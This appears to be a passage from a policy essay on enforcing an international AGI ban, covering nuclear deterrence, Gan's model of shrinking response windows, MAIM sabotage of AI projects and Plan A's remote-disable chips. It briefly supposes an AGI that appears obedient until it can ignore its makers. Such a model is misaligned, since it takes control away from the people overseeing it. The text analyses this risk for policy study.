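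Part of the disagreement is about how much destruction a leader would accept. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is useless, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a small chance of one weapon surviving might deter an attack. American policy has long been based on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a partly successful strike has some value. On the American view, AI could change the balance of threats well before it made a perfect strike possible. But a government would have to be very determined, or very desperate, to accept the loss of several cities for an advantage in AI.

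The other disagreement is about whether rivals could adapt as fast as AI improved. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that deterrence could weaken if AI improved within months while rivals took years to adapt. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for a time because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. If a breakthrough consisted only of better software for analysing data a state already had, its rivals might not notice it.

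This is the most dangerous possibility for a ban, because a hidden project could produce better software. But software could only locate the weapons. The interceptors and new satellites that the violator would need to survive if it missed some would take years to build, and other states could watch the launches. Pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as data centres, which might conceal their purpose but not their number. A violator would have to choose between striking early without a good defence and building the defence in view of rivals who could add missiles and decoys.

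Fear of a disarming strike could cause harm even if nobody could carry one out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states worried about losing their weapons would move closer to firing on ambiguous warnings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which covers particular military uses of AI rather than AGI, similarly argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to automate them in dangerous ways. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces instead of staking its security on being first.

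Nuclear deterrence also protects some states much better than others. A violator could use its lead against countries that have no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to risk its own cities for them. Fearon thinks it might even seize territory from a nuclear power that did not consider that territory vital. Such attacks would seriously harm the victims but would not give the violator a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals.

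### The American monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States once had the kind of lead the objection describes. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

The American nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. The table gives two sets of figures for the stockpile, one from the US Department of Energy (DOE) and a higher one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

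| Year | Warheads (DOE) | Warheads (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, one plan called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet urban centres at a time when the United States had nine. The stockpile was so secret that the planners did not know its size. They also expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers, so perhaps six of the nine bombs would have reached their targets.

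Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. According to Blackwell's review *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a book by the political scientist George Quester lists the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the advocates of preventive war. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, to prevent a worse war later. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a 1947 report on the Bikini atomic tests that urged the United States to be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the president should consider this change in policy. Truman rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the Air Force relieved General Orvil Anderson of his command for advocating it in public.

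The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because a war might not have worked. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the people's will to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Quester puts more weight on politics, arguing that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also thinks victory would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons only temporarily. The monopoly also gave the United States little bargaining power over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

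The comparison with AGI is imperfect. A state that had broken a treaty to gain its lead might have fewer scruples than Truman, so Quester's explanation may not apply to it. AGI could also speed up weapons production, whereas the United States struggled to make a few dozen bombs. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons at the time, while a violator would face several nuclear-armed states, so the violator's task would be harder than the one American leaders declined.

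Rivals may also find it harder to tell who is ahead. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that any comparable signal will reveal the first superintelligence. The lack of a signal would help a violator hide, but it would also make coercion harder. A rival that doesn't believe in the violator's power has no reason to give in, and a demonstration that convinced it would expose the project.

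In *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to be brief and harmless, given the country's reputation and war-weariness. They thought a new monopoly could arise only if states banned the bomb and one of them secretly broke the ban, perhaps merely for fear that others were doing the same. They considered this one of the worst situations imaginable and wanted safeguards that were close to 100 percent effective. Their argument is more convincing for a world without nuclear weapons than for an AI ban in today's world, which has thousands of them.

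### What the winner would do

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asks what a state would do with a lead of a year or two. Once rivals knew AGI was possible, they would rush to build their own. The leader could hack their projects, bomb their laboratories, sell them the technology, or do nothing and enjoy rapid growth until they caught up. Gwern thinks governments would probably avoid the drastic options, as the United States did after 1945, and would therefore lose the lead.

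He is arguing against people who want an open race, but his question is even harder to answer for a covert violator. The United States could at least show the world that it had the bomb. To use its AGI openly, a violator would have to admit that it had broken the ban, which would give other states strong reason to restart their own programmes. If it kept the secret, it could use the AGI only in ways that looked ordinary.

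A leader could also try to outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone. After its economy had doubled every year for ten years, it could buy allies, develop the seabed and space before anyone else, and perhaps afford the enormous defences that Pimpale describes. Some people might consider the contest over at that point.

This plan depends on rivals doing nothing for most of a decade. If an equal rival followed within two years, the leader's economy would end up at most about four times the size of the rival's. North Korea's survival suggests that even a thousandfold advantage does not force a nuclear power to give up what it values most. Fearon argues more generally that a confrontation in the nuclear age is more like an auction than a wrestling match, with each side bidding the risk of nuclear war it will accept. The richer side does not necessarily care more about the outcome.

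Growth would still matter a great deal. A rival could keep its territory and government but lose most of its influence elsewhere, as other countries came to depend on the leader for goods and technology. The leader might eventually pay for defences that made retaliation ineffective. In both cases the leader's advantage would come from many years of open growth, which other states would have time to notice and oppose.

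### How the lead could be lost

A violator could lose its lead to theft, because its main asset would be a file. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. The violator's own workers or a foreign intelligence service might copy it. Soviet spies gave Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AGI would need only enough chips to run it.

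Other states would have far more chips than the violator, so a lead that took years to build could disappear within weeks if one of them stole the model. If the violator's project were the size of the one in Plan A's China branch, a rival using just 5 percent of the world's chips could run 20 times as many copies as the violator. Rivals might hesitate to run an AGI they did not understand, though, and they would have to suspend the ban themselves.

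Keeping the model in one guarded building would make theft harder but also limit its usefulness. To gain military or economic power, the violator would have to put copies into factories, command posts and weapons, where more people could steal them and an enemy might capture them. Smaller models might do some of this work, but the most valuable tasks would probably need the full system.

Research ideas can leak even if the file does not. Pimpale attributes the small gaps between today's AI companies largely to researchers who change employers and take secrets with them. He expects governments to restrict such moves as AI becomes a matter of national security, and a covert project would restrict them from the start. However, a violator that reached AGI with a few hundred thousand chips would have a method that needs so few chips that many other states could use it if one of its researchers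 fled and explained it.

The violator might also fail to control its AGI. A secret team could not ask outside experts to check its work, and fear of discovery would push it to hurry. An AGI with aims of its own might appear obedient until it had enough power to ignore its makers, and the AGI would then hold the lead instead of the state. Less serious faults could also be dangerous. For example, a leader considering a disarming strike would have to trust that the system had located every submarine, and nobody could test this before the strike.

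Finally, an obedient AGI could still lead to the kind of coup that Katzke and Futerman fear. In a paper that Fearon cites, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden warn that a head of state, a general or the leaders of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. A covert project would make this easier, because courts, legislators and most of the army would not know about it. Its leaders would have good reason to seize power at home before they confronted any nuclear-armed rival abroad.

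## Whether other states could respond in time

In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that arms negotiators were working hard on ways to detect violations but neglecting what would happen next. A government considering cheating wants to know what the other side will do when it finds out, and the other side may do very little. Its evidence may be disputable, its voters may not want to pay for new weapons, and its leaders may not want to admit that their treaty has failed. In March 1935, for example, Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed.

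American officials later made a similar point about nuclear arms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a 1989 assessment of how to verify the START treaty. According to the assessment, the government had to collect information, judge whether any cheating mattered strategically, and have countermeasures that would work in time.

### The timing condition

Let T be the time from the start of a violation until the violator has a decisive lead. Other states need a time D to discover the violation, E to evaluate the evidence and choose a response, and A for the response to take effect. They can stop the violator only if

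D + E + A < T.

Suppose that T is five years and that discovery takes three. If the other states then spend six months establishing the facts, sanctions that take two years to work will come too late, but an attack that destroys the project's chips within a week will be in time. Governments can easily take years to act after a discovery. After an exile group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, the United Nations took four years to impose sanctions.

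Other states would know least about T, because it depends on the violator's chips, algorithms and skill. T also depends on what makes a lead decisive. If the violator had to build factories or missile defences after reaching AGI, T would include several more years, and much of its activity in those years would be visible. If AGI soon made better software that was decisive by itself, T would be only slightly longer than the catch-up time.

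### A model with a shrinking window

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how the time available changes while a pause lasts. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops when the gap is G, and the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, the follower catches up in

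ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. When diffusion is at first four times as fast as the follower's own research, this comes to twice the original lead. Gan takes both the six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, and infers that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

If both countries pause and the follower breaks the agreement a year later, the gap is the same as before, but compute, which doubles every six months, has quadrupled. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research is now twice as fast. The catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61, because diffusion is no faster. If the follower breaks the agreement after two years, catching up takes 5.74 months.

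Gan then asks whether the two countries would still want the agreement. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. To calculate these payoffs, he assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, while developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. He also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. For example, when both comply, a country that expects half the control gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

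If the leader discovers a violation in time, it resumes its own programme, and both countries return to a race, which is worth 1.0 to the violator. If the probability of discovery in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is the better choice unless q is at least about 0.32. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month and the response window is w months, q is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterring cheating therefore requires mw to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

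An agreement gives each country 1.5 more than a race would, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m. Countries will therefore accept an m of at most 0.0556, so w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The table assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the catch-up time.

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month (m) | Value of complying, after monitoring costs |
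|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring closely enough to deter a violation would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would do better to race. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last at least until month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remained in the planned 36-month pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could pass it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not reach an agreement at all.

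Slow responses shorten the agreement too. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. A fixed detection standard also stops working as the pause goes on. Inspectors who can find any violation within ten months are fast enough at the start, but after a year the follower would overtake the leader before they reported.

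Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months. Such countries could never start an agreement at Gan's basic monitoring cost, but they could if that cost were halved.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan calls his calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain, and his dates depend heavily on it. Even at the start of the pause, monitoring takes 57 percent of what each country gains from the agreement. Kokotajlo expects the first verification hardware for Plan A to cost less than $10 billion, which is small compared with what is at stake. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to about three weeks. But governments may not be able to detect more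 at that price, because small hidden sites are hard to find however much they spend. Gan also leaves out what a state loses when inspectors learn its military secrets.

The model's standard of success is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a violator would gain nothing on average by cheating, but it would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. A government that wanted to cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would need six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost more than three times the agreement's entire benefit.

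On the other hand, Gan counts the leader as having lost its position as soon as the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. But in his own simulation, a leader that waited all 36 months while the follower advanced would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 40, because the follower's own research runs at only an eighth of the leader's speed. The deadline matters only if the follower could benefit from a temporary lead, for instance by using it for cyberattacks.

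### Stopping the growth of compute

In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks because the follower's compute keeps growing. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If a ban stopped all growth in compute, his equations would give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. That is more than twice the critical window, so on his other assumptions the agreement could last indefinitely.

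Computing power would be harder to freeze under a real ban. The MIRI draft lets factories keep making chips under supervision, so each country's declared stock would keep growing. The later a state threw out the inspectors and seized its own data centres, the faster it could then move. A project limited to hidden chips would not have this advantage, because it could hardly replace chips that wore out. In Gan's model, the follower secretly resumes its normal programme with a growing supply of compute, so the model fits the seizure of declared chips better than a small covert project.

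Freezing the number of chips would also achieve little if algorithms kept improving, so the MIRI draft's restrictions on research matter as much as its limits on chips for how long other states would have to respond.

### What other states could do, and how fast

The times in this table are rough orders of magnitude, since hardly anyone has tried these measures against an AI project.

| Response | Time to take effect after a decision | What it requires |
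|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own programme | Weeks to many months | Chips, researchers and a model to start from |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Cooperation from the violator's trading partners |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours if attackers already have access, otherwise months | Knowledge of the project's systems |
| Air or missile strikes | Hours to days | The location of the chips |

Before choosing any of these, governments would want to establish the facts. In the MIRI draft, a state that suspects a violation asks the other for an explanation, and the other has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because software can spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. If doubts remain, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the inspectors must get access within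 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The operators couldn't remove 10,000 chips unseen in a day, but they could delete a model in minutes.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which could include destroying AI infrastructure. In theory, inspectors could be inside a building about a week after the first complaint. But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors. The procedure would therefore work much better against smaller countries than against the two most capable of building AGI.

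The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own verification programmes, with access to all the data that the treaty's technical body collects. Each could reach its own conclusion about whether the other was complying, but if the Council was deadlocked, each would have to decide alone what to do.

The least violent response would be for other states to resume their own AGI programmes, which they could do without knowing where the violator's chips are. How long this takes depends on how the ban has affected the industry. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers would have to replace those cables, and after a long ban many researchers would have left the field. A state that had stopped far short of AGI would also have as much progress to make as the violator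 did, and would start years later, though with far more chips.

A government might not want to restart, because that would mean returning to the race the ban was meant to prevent. In Gan's basic example a government does restart, because the influence it would recover is worth 1.2 and the added danger and expense only 0.8. But those payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when both countries race. His simulation of the race gives 80 percent, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting. A violator who knew this would not be deterred by the risk of discovery, however good the monitoring was. The threat to restart would become credible only after six months of safety research during the pause had made a race safe enough, and at the basic monitoring cost the agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

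Sanctions avoid that problem, but a violator that already has the chips and electricity it needs can keep working while its economy suffers. Sanctions could still stop it from buying replacement chips and spare parts, which would matter in a project lasting ten years. Only sabotage or force would work fast enough against a project that is close to finishing.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for using sabotage and force. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, because the attempt would endanger them whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it. Since every state can expect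 this, none has much reason to try. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe attacks, though they think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Spies first read a project's internal messages. Hackers or bribed employees then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If this is not enough, a state can launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power stations, and then bomb the data centres. As a last resort, it can threaten targets unrelated to AI.

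Hendrycks and colleagues believe states are already in this position without a treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification and the threat of force, each side would assume the other was cheating. But states could also use MAIM to enforce a ban, and a ban would address one of the main criticisms of MAIM, that nobody knows where the red line is. AI developers improve their systems continuously, often for ordinary commercial reasons, and rivals may disagree about when a project becomes threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues admit defining the thresholds is a "wicked" problem, one with no clear boundaries or final solution. They want states to explain in advance what they would attack, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from consumer services. A treaty that prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or groups of chips outside monitored sites, gives a much clearer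 line than "a bid for dominance".

Another criticism is that an attacker has to find its target. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest that this is too optimistic for sites that a state is trying to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and hackers could still get in. This is a good answer for the world's largest supercomputer, but a state violating a ban might need only a much smaller one.

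Dispersal would also make an attack less effective. If a project had 20 sites of equal size and an attack destroyed 15, it would keep a quarter of its computing power. By the earlier waiting-time formula, the loss would delay the project by about 15 months if its algorithms improved threefold each year, or by about three and a half years if they improved 1.5-fold. That may be long enough for a second attack, but the remaining sites would be better hidden. Threats against other targets wouldn't require finding the chips, but they would work only if the violator feared punishment enough to stop.

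The most serious criticism is that sabotage could start a war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use missiles. They also recommend making each side's readiness to attack well known, so that the victim does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. Finally, they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence.

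These recommendations conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may never know it was attacked. But a government that blames its own engineers has not been warned, and may try again. States that know their rivals practise such sabotage may also blame them for accidental failures. An open attack is a clear warning, but it is harder for the victim to ignore.

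The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also limited. A nuclear power can retaliate after missiles have hit its territory, even if it knows nothing about the enemy's laboratories. Under MAIM, states have to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival is building and how soon it will be ready, so MAIM is only as reliable as their knowledge of D and T.

### Going to war over a suspicion

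A government that suspected a nuclear-armed rival would have to decide how much evidence justified an attack. Let P be the probability that a violation is real and would become decisive if left alone, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and w the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If V is the loss from living under the rival's domination and N the loss from nuclear war, an attack is worthwhile only if

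P × s × V > w × N.

With illustrative values of 0.5 for s and 0.1 for w, an attack is justified only if P exceeds 20 percent when the two disasters are equally bad, or 40 percent when nuclear war is twice as bad. If nuclear war is five times as bad, an attack would not be justified even if P were 100 percent. In the earlier example of combining evidence, two strong and independent clues raised the chance of a violation from 5 to 57 percent. If only half of real violations would become decisive, P would be only 28 percent. Governments would have to decide while the suspected state denied the evidence, and it might offer an innocent explanation, as Moscow did with its story about contaminated meat.

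Some supporters of a ban think this understates how determined the parties would be. They argue that a government would stop its own AI industry only if it believed that AGI could kill everyone or give its owner control of the world. A government that believed this would also accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a violator. It could say so in advance, so a rival would expect to be attacked and would not try. The MIRI researcher who explained the draft treaty expects leaders who share even part of his fear to tell other states to prove their compliance or lose their data centres. On this view, a ban with weak enforcement is hardly possible, because governments too complacent to enforce a ban would not sign one.

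Signing the ban is weaker evidence of what a government would later do than this argument implies. Limiting an industry costs money, while attacking a nuclear power could kill millions of people within hours, and a government may be willing to do the first but not the second. It might also have signed because of public pressure, or to hold back a rival that was ahead. Even a government that was afraid when it signed may have different leaders 15 years later, who have never seen the danger they are supposed to prevent.

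At the critical moment, backing down would also look safer to other states than attacking. An attack might bring retaliation the same day, whereas the rival's AGI might fail or prove less powerful than expected. If the violator expects its opponents to think this way, their threats will not deter it. Supporters of enforcement answer that the violator would face the same choice. After losing a few data centres to a limited strike, it could accept the loss or start a nuclear war that would destroy it, so it too would have reason to back down. This is a fair reply, but each side could then expect the other to give way, which is how states end up in wars that neither wants. Bombing has also often made countries more determined, and a government with a small secret project might respond to a strike by starting a much larger one.

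The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. That decision was easier than one about an ambiguous AI project in a nuclear-armed state would be, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the United States knew roughly what China was building.

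Threats of force would therefore be most credible against countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. Few of these countries could secretly assemble enough chips and specialists to build AGI. Threats would have some deterrent effect on the United States or China, but how much is uncertain, so it would be unwise to design a ban that depended on them.

### Ways of gaining time

Plan A tries to make a forceful response less dangerous by preparing for it. It calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", which thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as a version of MAIM. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next door to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next door to the United States. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the chips would also stop working unless they regularly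 received an encrypted "continue" message from the rival. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would withhold the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the sites would be in third countries so that an attack on them need not kill anyone or start a world war.

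The plan needs this because it lets compute grow throughout the agreement. Forethought compares the accumulated chips and knowledge to dry tinder. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a violator could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using all the techniques the deal had prohibited, and that a growing number of companies and countries could do this during the 2030s. Destroying the new data centres would return the parties roughly to where they were before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes an open breakdown of the agreement as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project.

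Withholding a message would be faster than any other response, and it would not require anyone to fire a missile. But it would affect only declared chips that were built to need the messages. A project running on older, hidden chips would continue, and it might even gain if compute were destroyed generally. The covert project in Plan A's China branch is outmatched in compute by about 400 to one. If the parties destroyed only what they had built since the deal, most of that disadvantage would remain. If they also destroyed 99 percent of the original stock, the disadvantage would fall to four to one.

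A state might also hesitate to turn off its rival's data centres. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by the later 2030s, so turning off the country's data centres would stop much of its economy. The threat would strongly deter an obvious violation, but a government would be unlikely to carry it out over a small or doubtful one, especially when its rival could do the same in return. Acting on a false alarm would do enormous economic damage, and a state that wanted to escape the deal could use a false accusation as an excuse to destroy its rival's industry.

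Governments could try to learn how much time they have instead of trying to increase it. The supervised shadow project that MIRI's researcher considers would be a way to do this. If experts thought a covert project could take anywhere from two to fifteen years, cautious governments would have to treat every suspicion as urgent. But if the supervised team, with as many chips as a covert project, were still far from AGI after five years, governments could take more time over evidence and rely on milder responses. If the team advanced quickly, governments would know that they had to tighten inspections.

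The estimate would be only as accurate as the guess about the violator's chips and talent, and a shadow team might miss an idea that the real one found. The project's methods could also leak to the states it was meant to guard against. A deeper difficulty, MIRI's researcher points out, is that if international supervision were enough to make such work safe, the world would not need a ban. A less dangerous version might use small models to test only how much algorithms had improved, and estimate the rest. It would reveal less about whether those methods worked at scale, which governments would most want to know.

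Under Gan's proposal for matched safety research, both countries would promise to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. This would make the agreement more valuable to both sides, so they would be less tempted to leave it and willing to pay more for monitoring, although it would not slow down a violator. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. When he applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in his example, the critical window shrinks from 6.89 to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The improvement holds even if monitoring costs up to 27 percent more. Its size is speculative, because he applied a simulated effect to a risk figure he chose himself.

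Better protection against theft would lengthen the window. If diffusion from the leader were half as fast, the follower in Gan's model would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Slowing diffusion conflicts with Plan A's policy of publishing research.

Finally, the parties could set an end date. A violator can't overtake the leader in secret if the leader is due to restart before the violator catches up. With Gan's basic figures, monitoring deters violations until month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.89 months. If the pause ended about 26 months after it began, the scheduled restart would protect the leader from month 18.9 onward, and the two countries could keep the agreement throughout. Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts would last five years, so it would also need cheaper monitoring or some of the other measures.

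An end date also has drawbacks. As it approached, both countries would prepare to race, and they might have to resume development before anyone had solved the safety problems. A ban meant to last for decades, like the MIRI draft, could not rely on a scheduled restart. To give other states time to respond to a violation, it would have to limit both compute and algorithmic progress for as long as it lasted.
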